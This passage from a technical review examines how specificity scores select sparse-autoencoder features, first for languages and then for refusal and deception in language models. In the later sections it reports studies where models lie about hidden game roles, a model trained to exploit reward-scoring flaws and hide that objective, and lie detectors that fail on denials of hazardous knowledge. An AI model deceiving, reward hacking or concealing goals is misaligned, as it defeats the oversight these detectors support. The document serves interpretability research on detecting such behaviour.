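A feature that fires only on Hindi might represent the language or the Devanagari script in which it is normally written. In most multilingual panels the two appear together, so no index can distinguish them. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated them by converting the same sentences into the Latin alphabet and repeating the selection. They used LAPE for neurons and SAE-LAPE for features, in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

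They measured agreement between two selections as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. For native and romanised text, this was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If each selection had 100 units, the two would share about 20 units in the 1B model and 40 in the 8B model. The units selected for romanised text were not the English units either. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different selection.

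Shuffling the words of each sentence provided a comparison, since it destroys the grammar but keeps the script and vocabulary. Agreement between the original and shuffled selections was about 0.60, or 75 shared units out of 100. Strict cut-offs lower the agreement between any two selections, because a feature that fires in 99% of native texts and 97% of romanised ones counts as a mismatch. The same cut-offs applied to the shuffled texts, so this comparison helps to rule out the cut-offs as the explanation for differences between the native and romanised selections.

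Verma and colleagues tested whether the models could understand romanised text by having them translate it into English and scoring the results by their similarity to a reference translation. Llama-3-8B scored 0.75 on ordinary Russian and 0.67 on romanised Russian, so it understood both. For Japanese, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.14, and for Korean from 0.68 to 0.14. The evidence that script explains the mismatch is therefore strong for Russian but weak for Japanese and Korean, where poor comprehension could explain it instead.

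They also tested whether switching off the selected neurons affects the model's performance. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the Hindi neurons that appeared in both the original and shuffled selections multiplied perplexity by 2.79, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. Other results were less consistent. The same test in English lowered perplexity in Llama-3-8B, and in Gemma-2-2B, switching off some random sets of neurons changed perplexity by a factor of three or more.

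Another of their experiments shows that perplexity can mislead. They took the Hindi neurons that appeared only for native script and replaced their activations with averages from English text. In many cases Llama-3.2-1B stopped writing Hindi and continued in fluent English, yet its perplexity fell to 31% of its normal value, which looks like a great improvement.

Behaviour panels can have the same confound. If most refusals open with an apology and "I can't", a feature for that wording will look specific to refusal. Rewording or translating the refusals, which is the equivalent of romanisation, tests whether the same features still rank highest. Shuffling the words also helps, because a shuffled lie no longer asserts anything. A feature that still activates more strongly on shuffled lies than on shuffled honest answers is probably responding to vocabulary.

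### Adding the firing rate, or comparing whole distributions

LAPE discards a neuron's overall activity when it converts rates to shares, then uses a threshold to bring some of it back. A 2026 revision by Zhang and colleagues puts activity into the score itself. As *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the revised score is

$$\text{score} = H - \lambda\, r_{\max}$$

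where $H$ is the entropy, $r_{\max}$ is the neuron's highest firing rate in any language, and $\lambda$ sets how much that rate counts. Lower scores are better. On the invented panel, with entropy in bits and text firing rates, the four features score as follows:

| Feature | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 1.65 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Rare | 0 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
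| Dense | 2.57 | 0.77 | −1.93 |
| Shared | 1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |

The leading feature ranks above the rare one only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.2, but the dense feature ranks above the leading one once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.8, so no value of $\lambda$ puts the leading feature first. Rewarding frequent activity makes sense for languages, whose features should fire often. In a search for deception features, the revision would replace rare false candidates with dense ones, unless the researcher also limits the background rate.

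The distribution-aware method drops firing rates altogether and compares all of a neuron's activation values. For each pair of languages, it measures how far the two distributions of values overlap:

$$S(k, k') = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. The method splits the languages into two groups to minimise the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other. If that overlap is below a cut-off, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the languages in the smaller group.

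In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the neurons that the paper's method selected for single languages did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language as disabling those LAPE selected, measured on Wikipedia text. The paper also compared selectivity, the ratio of damage in the target languages to damage in the others, using equal numbers of neurons. Its method scored 4 to 8 times as high as LAPE on this model but only 1.1 to 1.9 times as high as the revised LAPE, so the simpler change would have given much of the gain. On a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the paper's method scored 2.6 to 3.5 times as high as the revised LAPE.

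The method also found English neurons that had an effect when disabled, whereas disabling the ones LAPE selected had no measurable effect. Some neurons distinguish English by the size of their negative values, which LAPE treats as inactive. The method assigned 93% of the Chinese neurons to groups of languages rather than to Chinese alone, most often to Chinese and Japanese together.

The paper tested its method only on neurons, and part of the method's advantage would disappear on SAE features, which have no negative values. The method would still detect differences in activation strength. In the earlier example of a feature that reaches 10 on lies and 1 on closing brackets, the distributions of text maxima do not overlap. The grouping would also assign the shared feature to both deceptive and honest answers.

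The overlap also penalises rare features, because a feature that rarely fires in two conditions has nearly identical distributions in both. If a feature fires on at most a share $r$ of the texts in each condition, the overlap is at least $1-r$. For the rare feature, that is 0.997, so no reasonable cut-off would select it. But if a feature fires on 40% of lies and on nothing else, its distribution on lies still has an overlap of 0.60 with its distribution in every other condition. A cut-off that required nearly separate distributions would reject this feature, as the 98% filter does.

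### Thresholds decide what counts as specific

These studies share an entropy formula but differ in almost everything around it:

| Study | Units | Entropy cut-off | Minimum activity | Rule for assigning a language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Neurons | Lowest 1% | 95th percentile of firing rates | Every language above the minimum |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Neurons | Lowest 5% | 95th percentile of firing rates | Every language above the minimum |
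| Andrylie and colleagues | SAE features | None | 10% of tokens and 98% of texts | One language, with all others below 50% of its rate |
| Verma and colleagues | SAE features | None listed | 10% of tokens and 98% of texts | Languages at 80% or more of the highest rate |

The last two rows both describe SAE-LAPE, but they use different rules. A feature with a rate of 30% in Hindi and 20% in Marathi counts as specific to Hindi under the second rule but not the first. The guaranteed minimum for tau is 0.5 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second.

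*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* describes LAPE as "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". With the default settings, the number of selected neurons varied between programming languages, which made the languages hard to compare, so the researchers took about 400 neurons for each. But this means that even a language with few neurons of its own gets about 400. For C# and Java, which resemble several other languages, the researchers struggled to find neurons that they could disable without harming the other languages. A list of the top hundred deception features has the same weakness, because it will contain a hundred features even if the SAE has no deception features.

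The choice of panel mattered as much as the thresholds. English neurons are hard to isolate when English is compared with other human languages, but when it was compared with programming languages, the researchers could disable English neurons with little effect on code. Papers that report results for a behaviour should therefore list every condition and cut-off, and show how many of the selected features are still selected when the cut-offs change.

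## What feature scores have found for refusal and deception

Researchers looking for refusal and deception features have mostly compared two groups of texts, such as refused and answered requests, instead of scoring features over a whole panel. Their results therefore depend heavily on which texts are in the second group.

Refusal is easier to study than deception, because a reader can usually tell from the output whether the model refused. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, had three people label 450 responses. Each pair agreed on 90% to 95% of the labels. Where all three agreed, an automatic classifier matched them 96% of the time. The disputed responses included requests for clarification and answers that stated a limitation and then partly helped.

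### Separating harm from refusal

Harm is often the reason a model refuses a request, so a feature that fires on refused requests may represent the harm, the refusal or both. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harm from refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing seven categories of harmful request.

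Yeo and colleagues began with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In each layer, they kept the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction. They then estimated how strongly each of these features affected the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", and listed the 20 with the strongest effect for each category of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. They treated these as refusal features and the rest as harm features.

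Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random feature sets 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This suggests that the model's detection of harm activates its refusal features.

The rule for sorting the features works like a crude specificity index, in which refusal features correspond to housekeeping genes. A graded index would lose less information. A feature that matters equally in six categories and not at all in the seventh has a tau of 0.17, and one that matters in only one category has a tau of 1, but the rule classifies both as harm features. Ranking 21st in a single category is also enough to move a feature from the refusal group to the harm group.

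All seven categories contain harmful requests that the model usually refuses, so a general harm feature like the one in Claude could appear on every list without representing refusal. A different index would not solve this more basic problem. To distinguish harm features from refusal features, the panel needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### The refusal separation score

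Joad and colleagues sort requests in exactly this way, by whether the model should decline them and whether it did. Their refusal separation score uses two of the four resulting groups:

$$\Delta_i = r_i(\text{should decline, refused}) - r_i(\text{harmless, answered})$$

where $r_i$ is the share of requests in a group on which feature $i$ fires. They leave out the other two groups because the model behaved abnormally there, but those groups are the ones that separate harm from refusal. Suppose one feature responds to harmful requests and another to refusals:

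| Group or score | Harm feature | Refusal feature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 90% | 90% |
| Harmful, answered | 90% | 5% |
| Harmless, refused | 5% | 90% |
| Harmless, answered | 5% | 5% |
| Refusal separation score | 85 points | 85 points |
| Tau over the four groups | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Refused minus answered, for the same kind of request | 0 points | 85 points |

Neither the separation score nor tau can distinguish the features, because each is active in two of the four groups. The difference appears only when a researcher compares refused and answered requests of the same kind.

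Joad and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters in practice. In Gemma-2-9B, they computed one direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, and another that separates refused harmless requests from answered harmless ones. If both directions represented refusal, they should be similar, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.10, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It rose to 0.39 when they built the first direction from another dataset, so the two may have something in common. These figures come from the model's ordinary activations, but features chosen by the separation score could easily have the same problem.

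The score also needs more data than 32 requests per group. For a feature that fires on 10% of requests in both groups, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points. Among thousands of features, some would get a high score by chance.

The two studies also show that refusal features can be active before the reply begins. Yeo and colleagues found that theirs peaked on the chat markers at the end of the prompt, and Joad and colleagues measured activity only at the token just before the response. A panel that measures only response tokens, as the invented one does, could therefore miss these features. Measuring a single position just before the response would also keep text length from affecting the firing rate. But raw code and web pages contain no response, so a refusal panel would have to replace them with chat requests, for example to write a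 program or summarise a web page.

### Shared and category-specific features

Joad and colleagues applied their score to 11 categories of request. Some concerned hate speech, crime or other harmful content. Others asked for something the model could not do, treated the model as a person or left out necessary information. For each category, the researchers ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B at each of three layers and kept the top 1,000 per layer.

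The paper reports that between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer, and concludes that refusals share a common core. Those totals are inconsistent with the paper's tables. Any feature on all 11 lists must also be on the two most dissimilar lists, but those two have only 787, 767 and 731 features in common at the three layers. That is still far more than the 61 features that two random lists would share.

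Some of the overlap may be an artefact. Only a small part of the dictionary fires at any one position, and the score uses one position in each of a few dozen requests. If only 300 features had a positive score in a category, the other 700 places in the list would go to features that scored zero, most of which never fired. Sorting software often breaks ties in the same order, so the same inactive features would appear in every list. Ten of the 11 categories also use the same pool of harmless requests, so a feature with low activation on those requests gets a higher score in all ten.

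Requiring a minimum number of firings would remove the silent features, and using a separate set of harmless requests for each category would remove the other problem. Researchers could then compute tau from each feature's firing rates over the 11 categories, which would show how widely the feature is shared without depending on a cut-off at rank 1,000.

The features that appeared in only some categories have labels such as "visual art request", "crime how-to requests" and "time-bound stock-pick advice". These labels describe what the user asked for, not how the model refused. A panel that included answered requests on the same subjects, such as a question about how stock markets work, would show whether the features are related to refusal.

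GPT-4 labelled each feature after reading the 20 requests that activated it most, and the labels changed with the set of requests. On the combined data, GPT-4 labelled feature 7137 "Missing-input/external-content requests". It labelled the same feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on requests about crime, and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on requests the model could not fulfil. Joad and colleagues conclude that such features have several meanings. But the feature might have one broad meaning, such as "request to decline", and GPT-4 might have based each label on the particular examples it saw.

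The study's refusal directions could also help weight a panel. The directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.42 for hate speech and incomplete requests. Clustering produced two main groups, one for harmful or inappropriate content and one for requests that the model could not fulfil or understand. A researcher could use these groups as the tree in the weighted indices, so that six kinds of harmful request do not outweigh one kind of unclear request. But the similarities may partly reflect the topics of the requests, so the tree needs checking by hand.

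### Comparing refusals with two kinds of negative

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, use a stricter contrast to find features that make Qwen3.5 models refuse more reliably. They compare each feature's mean activation on refusals with its mean on two other kinds of answer and subtract whichever is higher:

$$\Delta_i = \mu_i^{\text{refusal}} - \max\left(\mu_i^{\text{neutral}},\ \mu_i^{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

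Comparing refusals with neutral answers to ordinary instructions rules out features for the general style of an assistant, and comparing them with the model's unsafe answers to harmful requests rules out features for harmful content. Suppose a style feature averages 3.0 on refusals, 2.8 on neutral answers and 0 on unsafe ones. Subtracting the average of the last two values from the first gives a score of 1.6, but subtracting the higher of the two gives only 0.2.

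The same idea extends to a full panel by subtracting the strongest rival's value from the target's. On the invented deception panel, the dense feature scores 30 percentage points, the leading one 20, the rare one 0.3 and the shared one 0. This method correctly gives the rare and shared features low scores, but it ranks the dense feature first, which the ratio to the strongest rival with a pseudocount does not.

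The refusal examples are the weakest part of the contrast in *REINS*. The unmodified 4B model refused only 3.7% of the harmful requests in the main test, and the researchers supplied refusals instead of collecting the model's own. They made 16 examples by combining four instructions with four fixed answers. With only four distinct answers, a feature for a phrase common to all four would score as well as a feature for refusal.

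Ding and colleagues also weight the scores by layer and by the kinds of text on which each feature is active. This reduces the influence of generic features but makes it harder to tell how much the activation contrast contributed. Steering with the chosen refusal features while suppressing a second set that supports harmful answers raised explicit refusals to 63.7%, which is the combined effect of both interventions.

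A feature that is inactive on both neutral and unsafe answers could still represent apology, inability or formal politeness rather than refusal. Ruling these out would take further comparison conditions, such as apologies for a late delivery, honest statements that a file is missing, and stories in which a character turns down an invitation.

### Tone and stock phrases

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows how much of an apparent refusal signal can come from style. It tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model's refusals were statements that it did not know the answer, rather than refusals of questions it considered harmful. The paper did not test whether the two kinds share a mechanism. Some of Joad and colleagues' directions have low similarity to each other, which is a reason to doubt that features for one kind of refusal would always work for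 the other.

The paper ranked features separately by how strongly they responded to the refusal direction, how closely their own directions matched it, and how much more active they were on refusals than on wrong answers. Only feature 2191, which represents the usual opening of a refusal, was in the top eight of all three rankings. Nearly all the refusals began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

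Feature 2191 fired on all 147 refusals but also on 49% of the 402 wrong answers, so its recall was 100% but its precision across the two groups combined was about 43%. An apology feature fired on 97% of the refusals, even though its characteristic words, such as "sorry" and "oops", never appeared in the model's replies. Features can therefore indicate a tone that the output does not put into words, and reading the output is not enough to work out what they represent.

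The comparison between refusals and wrong answers is confounded by how recent the events were. All the refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's training data ended, but only 246 of the 402 wrong answers were. A feature that only detected recent events would therefore fire on 100% of refusals and 61% of wrong answers, which is not far from feature 2191's rates. The paper controlled for this in its classifier by comparing refusals only with wrong answers about recent events. It also steered with feature 2191, which made refusal openings much more likely, although only about a third of the resulting answers were full refusals. It did not steer with most of the other tone features, so the evidence for them is weaker.

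A panel could distinguish between these explanations by including correct answers about recent events, polite letters and official documents. A feature for official language would probably fire on all official documents, so its specificity for refusal would be low. It might still be useful for monitoring a model that always refuses in official language, but it would fail if the model changed its style.

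### Deciding what counts as a lie

A false answer is not necessarily deceptive, because the model may simply be wrong. To label an answer as a lie, researchers need evidence about what the model believed. The four tests in *Beyond Liars' Bench* obtain this evidence in different ways:

| What the model lies about | Evidence that it believes otherwise | AUROC, ordinary activations | AUROC, SAE features |
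|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | Its established answer about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Knowing a user's gender, which it must keep secret | It shows that it knows the gender in parallel tests | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful setting | Its previously established answer | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | It has previously shown the knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

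The AUROCs are for simple classifiers in Gemma-2-27B that the researchers trained on a separate set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. With either kind of input, the classifiers did clearly better than chance only on lies about the model itself.

None of this evidence is conclusive, because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, or retrieve a fact in one conversation and fail to retrieve it in another. Researchers can therefore mislabel honest mistakes as lies. Putting the relevant fact in the prompt makes this error less likely, because the fact is then in the model's context.

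### Silent deception features

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt of this kind in a game based on Secret Hitler, where players with hidden roles try to identify each other. The researchers gave each model an invented record of six rounds and told it that it was the secret leader of the Fascist team. The other players then demanded to know its side, and telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played as few as two games.

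Their definition of deception covers output that misrepresents the facts, misleads strategically or hides information, and does not refer to beliefs. That omission makes little difference in this game because the model's role is in the prompt, so denying it is a lie under almost any definition.

The researchers then examined features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using labels written by a language model. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Of the features expected to activate, only feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, did so reliably. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features with deception-related labels, but this did not prevent the lies.

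These results are good evidence that a label is not enough to find a deception feature. They do not show that the secrecy feature detects lying, because DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report how often it fired when a model told the truth in the same game. Every player with a hidden role has a secret, so the feature might be active whether the player lies or tells the truth, like the shared feature on the invented panel. The paper also gives no firing rates, so readers cannot tell whether the "silent" features fired on 1% of lies or 30%.

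In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the labels and used 149 prompts about insider trading. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but did not make it, or refused. They ranked features by the difference in mean activation between trades and refusals. The top features concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These topics and formats naturally appear when a model places an order.

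DeLeeuw and colleagues see the clear separation between the groups as promising for risk assessment, but the groups differ in whether the model traded, and a model can make an illegal trade without lying about it. Adding legal trades would improve the comparison most, because they would contain the same quantities and commands. Another condition could compare truthful and false reports about the same illegal trade.

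### Instructions to deceive

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defined its conditions by the instruction given to the model. Models judged statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false under three prompts. One told the model to be honest, one gave no such instruction, and one told it to be dishonest and answer incorrectly. The researchers averaged each SAE feature's activation at the last token before the answer, then compared the averages between instructions.

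Relative to the neutral prompt, the deceptive instruction changed the averages much more than the honest one did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shifts on statements about cities occurred around layers 10 to 15 of 32. The shifts also appeared on more varied statements, where a simple two-dimensional plot of the activations did not separate true from false. Some individual features also changed consistently under the deceptive instruction.

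However, the shift may be a response to the instruction itself, which contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly". Models also did not always follow the instruction. On one set of varied factual statements, Gemma-2-9B answered correctly 81% of the time under the neutral prompt and 44% under the deceptive one. Some of its false answers were probably ordinary mistakes.

Because Gemma sometimes answers truthfully when instructed to deceive, its true and false answers under that instruction could be compared to find features. The instruction's wording would be the same for both groups, so a feature that only responds to the word "dishonest" could not produce a difference. Restricting the comparison to statements that Gemma judged correctly under the neutral prompt would remove many of the false answers that were honest mistakes.

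One of the paper's measures also sets its threshold too low. It counts a feature as active in a condition if its mean activation exceeds 0.000001, and a single weak activation among thousands of statements is enough to exceed that. The measure therefore treats a feature that fired once the same as one that fired on every statement.

### Concealment and confession

A small experiment by an independent researcher shows how controls can narrow a list of deception features. The researcher used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to hide this. For each of 3,573 prompts, the data contained one response that concealed this objective and one that confessed to it.

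Of 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing responses after a strict correction for the number of features tested. The strongest examples again concerned style. One responded to standard phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise (such as "That's an excellent question") followed by a change of subject.

The researcher ran three controls:

- **Including the conversation.** Averaging over the whole conversation instead of just the final response made the difference disappear. The two responses in a pair share a prompt, so including it dilutes whatever distinguishes them.
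- **Changing the contrast.** The features showed no difference on another dataset, which contrasted exploiting the scoring flaws with not exploiting them. They were therefore not general markers of this model's bad behaviour.
- **Removing the training.** The original Llama, which had no hidden objective, processed the same responses. The difference for the praise feature fell by half, from 0.040 to 0.020. For another feature, it rose from 0.017 to 0.028, while for a third it fell from 0.017 to almost zero.

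In the last control, the original model had nothing to conceal, so any difference that remained must have come from the wording of the responses. The feature whose difference disappeared is the best candidate for further study, because its response to concealment depends on the training.

The experiment tests only correlation. The responses were already written, so the model processed examples of concealment instead of concealing anything itself. The researcher also averaged activations before passing them through the SAE, which can hide features that fire on only a few tokens.

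### Why the deception features were silent

The features labelled as deception in *The Secret Agenda* may have been silent because their labels were wrong, because the SAE has no feature for deception, or because different lies have too little in common for one feature to cover them. A panel with a separate column for each kind of lie, and honest answers from the same scenarios, could help distinguish these explanations:

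| Explanation | What the panel should show |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Some feature with an unrelated label fires on many kinds of lie and rarely on the matching honest answers |
| No single feature for deception | No feature separates lies from honest answers better than chance on new texts, even for one kind of lie |
| Several kinds of deception | Different features work for different kinds of lie, and none works for most of them |

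The simplest explanation for the silent features is that their labels are wrong. If the texts that most activate a feature are news reports about misinformation or stories about betrayal, its label will mention deception even though nobody is lying to the reader. The labels of two silent features explicitly mention news and political speech. Joad and colleagues found that the same feature received very different labels when the sample changed. DeLeeuw and colleagues selected features by their labels, so their results cannot show whether the dictionary contains a better feature.

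There is less evidence that SAEs lose the information needed to detect lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also trained classifiers on half of each test and evaluated them on the other half. These classifiers used the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive. Their AUROCs on the four tests were 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 with SAE features, and 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 with ordinary activations, so this SAE lost very little of that information.

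However, the classifiers could combine up to 131,072 features, so their success does not imply that any one feature represents deception. They may also have relied on incidental differences between the lies and truths in each test. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found no feature for confident false answers, but this is only weak evidence against a deception feature, because a model that confabulates may not represent its answer as false.

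The best evidence that deception takes several forms comes from detectors that fail on new kinds of lie. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, five types of classifier trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge, which means they ranked a truthful answer as more deceptive than a lie more than 80% of the time. *Beyond Liars' Bench* concludes that the model represents these denials and the lies used for training in opposite ways.

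Another possibility is that the classifiers learned something other than deception. When a model denies hazardous knowledge, its lie may sound like a cautious refusal, while the truthful answer admits to knowing something dangerous. A classifier that had learned to associate boldness with lying would score the truthful answer as more deceptive than the lie. The paper suggests that differences between the artificial training conversations and the tests contributed to the result. A panel that included refusals and honest statements of ignorance could test whether a feature tracks caution rather than deception, because a caution feature would fire on those as well as on the denials.

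Some features may be mislabelled, and deception may be several different behaviours. These explanations are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than the idea that the dictionary lacks features for deception. Wrong labels can explain why the expected features did not activate, and differences between lies can explain why classifiers trained on one kind often fail on another. If both explanations are correct, a search for a single deception feature will keep finding features for topics and scenarios, and researchers would do better to score each kind of lie separately.

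## Testing whether a high-scoring feature tracks the behaviour

A feature can score well on a panel, exceed chance and score well again on new texts, even if it responds only to words that usually accompany the behaviour. Specificity indices cannot rule this out, because they depend only on where the feature fires. Ruling it out requires experiments that change the text or the feature itself.

### Supposed reasoning features

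Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent step-by-step reasoning. They compared 1,000 texts containing worked reasoning with 1,000 passages of general web text, all cut to 64 tokens. For each feature, they took the maximum activation in each text, averaged these maxima within each group, and measured the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. They kept the 100 features with the largest gaps as candidates.

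They then found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them, often just three, into web text. If a feature represents reasoning, this should make little difference to its activity. Across 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the candidates became measurably more active. The effect was large, at least 0.8 standard deviations, for 23% to 66% of the candidates.

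Candidates that passed went through a harder test, in which Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to, then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that avoided the guessed pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the feature reached half its usual maximum, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the feature stayed below a twentieth of it. All 248 features tested this way failed. One, for example, fired on advice about wrapping plates separately for a house move, but not on a reworded calculation of the time between half past ten and noon.

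The test may be too strict on individual features. Some of the texts that Gemini wrote to be free of reasoning arguably contain it. In one, for example, a narrator works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf. Gemini also had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that classified 95% of texts correctly could still fail. No feature is known to represent reasoning, so the researchers could not check that such a feature would pass.

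Changing the index did not help. In one configuration, 90 of the top 100 features responded to inserted tokens. When Ma and colleagues ranked features by AUROC or by the ratio of firing rates instead, 95 and 96 did, respectively. With only two conditions, tau is one minus the ratio of the lower firing rate to the higher. If calculated with the same small pseudocount as the ratio Ma and colleagues used, tau would rank features that prefer reasoning in the same order and choose the same 100.

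Sparsity itself may favour features for stock words. Ma and colleagues model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over many other directions. A sparsity penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the penalty removes 0.25, and $\mathbf{g}$ covers 100 directions. The cue keeps three quarters of its strength. The other components are typically about 0.1 in size, so nearly all of them vanish, and less than 2% of their combined squared size survives.

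If refusals give many different reasons but all open with an apology, an SAE could likewise keep the apology and lose the reasoning. But this depends on the model's assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a behaviour does have one, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue.

### Removing the cue, then the behaviour

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured rates instead of giving each feature a pass or a fail. They looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle). For each kind, they chose the feature whose firing rate on that kind most exceeded its highest rate on any other kind or on general text. They set a threshold at which the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 general documents, and fixed both the feature and the threshold before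 testing.

For each kind, a language model then rewrote each of 100 held-out passages in two ways. The cue-free version kept the reasoning but not its usual words, and the cue-only version kept the words but not the reasoning. Cue-free recall is the share of cue-free texts on which the feature fires. Cue-only rejection is the share of cue-only texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

The study compared two token-level SAEs, the ordinary kind that encodes one token at a time, with chunk-level SAEs, which are trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging activations before encoding them would distort a token-level SAE's features, but chunk-level SAEs avoid this because they are trained on averages. For backtracking, one chunk-level SAE's feature had a cue-free recall of 66%, compared with under 5% for both token-level SAEs.

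The study also averages cue-free recall and cue-only rejection over all five kinds of reasoning. A feature that never fired would score 50%, because it would reject every cue-only text and miss every cue-free one. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. The lower-scoring SAE's features fired on cue-only texts about 48 percentage points more often than on cue-free ones, yet it had the highest recall on the original passages, so a researcher who tested only those would have preferred it. Three versions of a second chunk-level design scored 59% to 64%, which is better than never firing but far from reliable.

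The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs because the rewriting targeted the words that most strongly activated the token-level features. The scoring rule also affects the results. When the researchers pooled one token-level SAE's activations over 128-token passages and reset its threshold, its cue-only rejection for backtracking rose by 24 points, but its recall on the original passages fell by 31 points. To test a deception feature fairly, researchers should therefore target the words that activate it most strongly and report how they combine its activations across tokens.

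### Matched texts for deception and refusal

Suppose a candidate deception feature activates most strongly on phrases such as "to be completely honest". Suppose also that the model is helping to sell a house, and its instructions include the fact that the boiler failed its inspection in March. A buyer asks about the result.

| Reply | A feature for lying | A feature for the phrase | A feature for good news |
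|---|---|---|---|
| To be completely honest, the boiler passed in March. | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| As for the inspection, the boiler passed in March. | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| To be completely honest, the boiler failed in March. | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| As for the inspection, the boiler failed in March. | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The replies are similar in length, so the feature has roughly the same number of chances to activate on each. Comparing them can distinguish a feature for lying from one for the phrase, but not from one for good news. To separate lying from good news, the researcher changes one word of the instructions so that the boiler in the scenario has passed. The replies reporting a pass are now true, so a feature for lying should stop activating on them, while a feature for good news should continue. A feature for contradictions in general would still look like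 a lying feature, so the test also needs contradictions that aren't lies, such as a character in a story misremembering a date.

Suppose a candidate feature for refusal responds to apologies and to "can't", and a user asks for a reference letter that adds three years to a past job.

| Opening of the reply | Refuses | Usual words |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't write a letter with those dates. | Yes | Yes |
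| Those dates are false, so the letter will have to stay unwritten. | Yes | No |
| I'm sorry you can't reach your old manager. Here is the letter. | No | Yes |
| It's a shame your old manager has left. Here is the letter. | No | No |

All four replies answer the same request, so a feature for dishonest requests cannot separate them. The design does not work for refusal features that fire before the reply begins, because their activations are identical in all four cases. Testing those features requires pairs of similar requests, one that the model refuses and one that it answers.

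A model given hand-written replies reads a lie or a refusal instead of producing one. A researcher can use these replies to discard features that track the wording, then sample many of the model's own replies and sort those into the same four groups.

### Why a feature can detect a behaviour without causing it

A specificity score depends only on when the encoder makes a feature fire, whereas steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. Training links the two because the SAE must reconstruct the activations, but it does not require that adding the decoder direction change what the model writes.

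A feature can therefore detect lies without causing any. It might respond to a lie that the model has already told, or later layers might not use its direction. Conversely, Claude's general harm feature helps cause refusals but detects them poorly, because it also fires on descriptions of crime.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gave individual features in Gemma 2 models an input score, which is high if the feature fires on the words its direction promotes, and an output score, which is high if steering with the feature makes the model produce those words. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks,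 that the features with the top statistical scores were not the best choice. It suggests adding the related features that a concept has split into.

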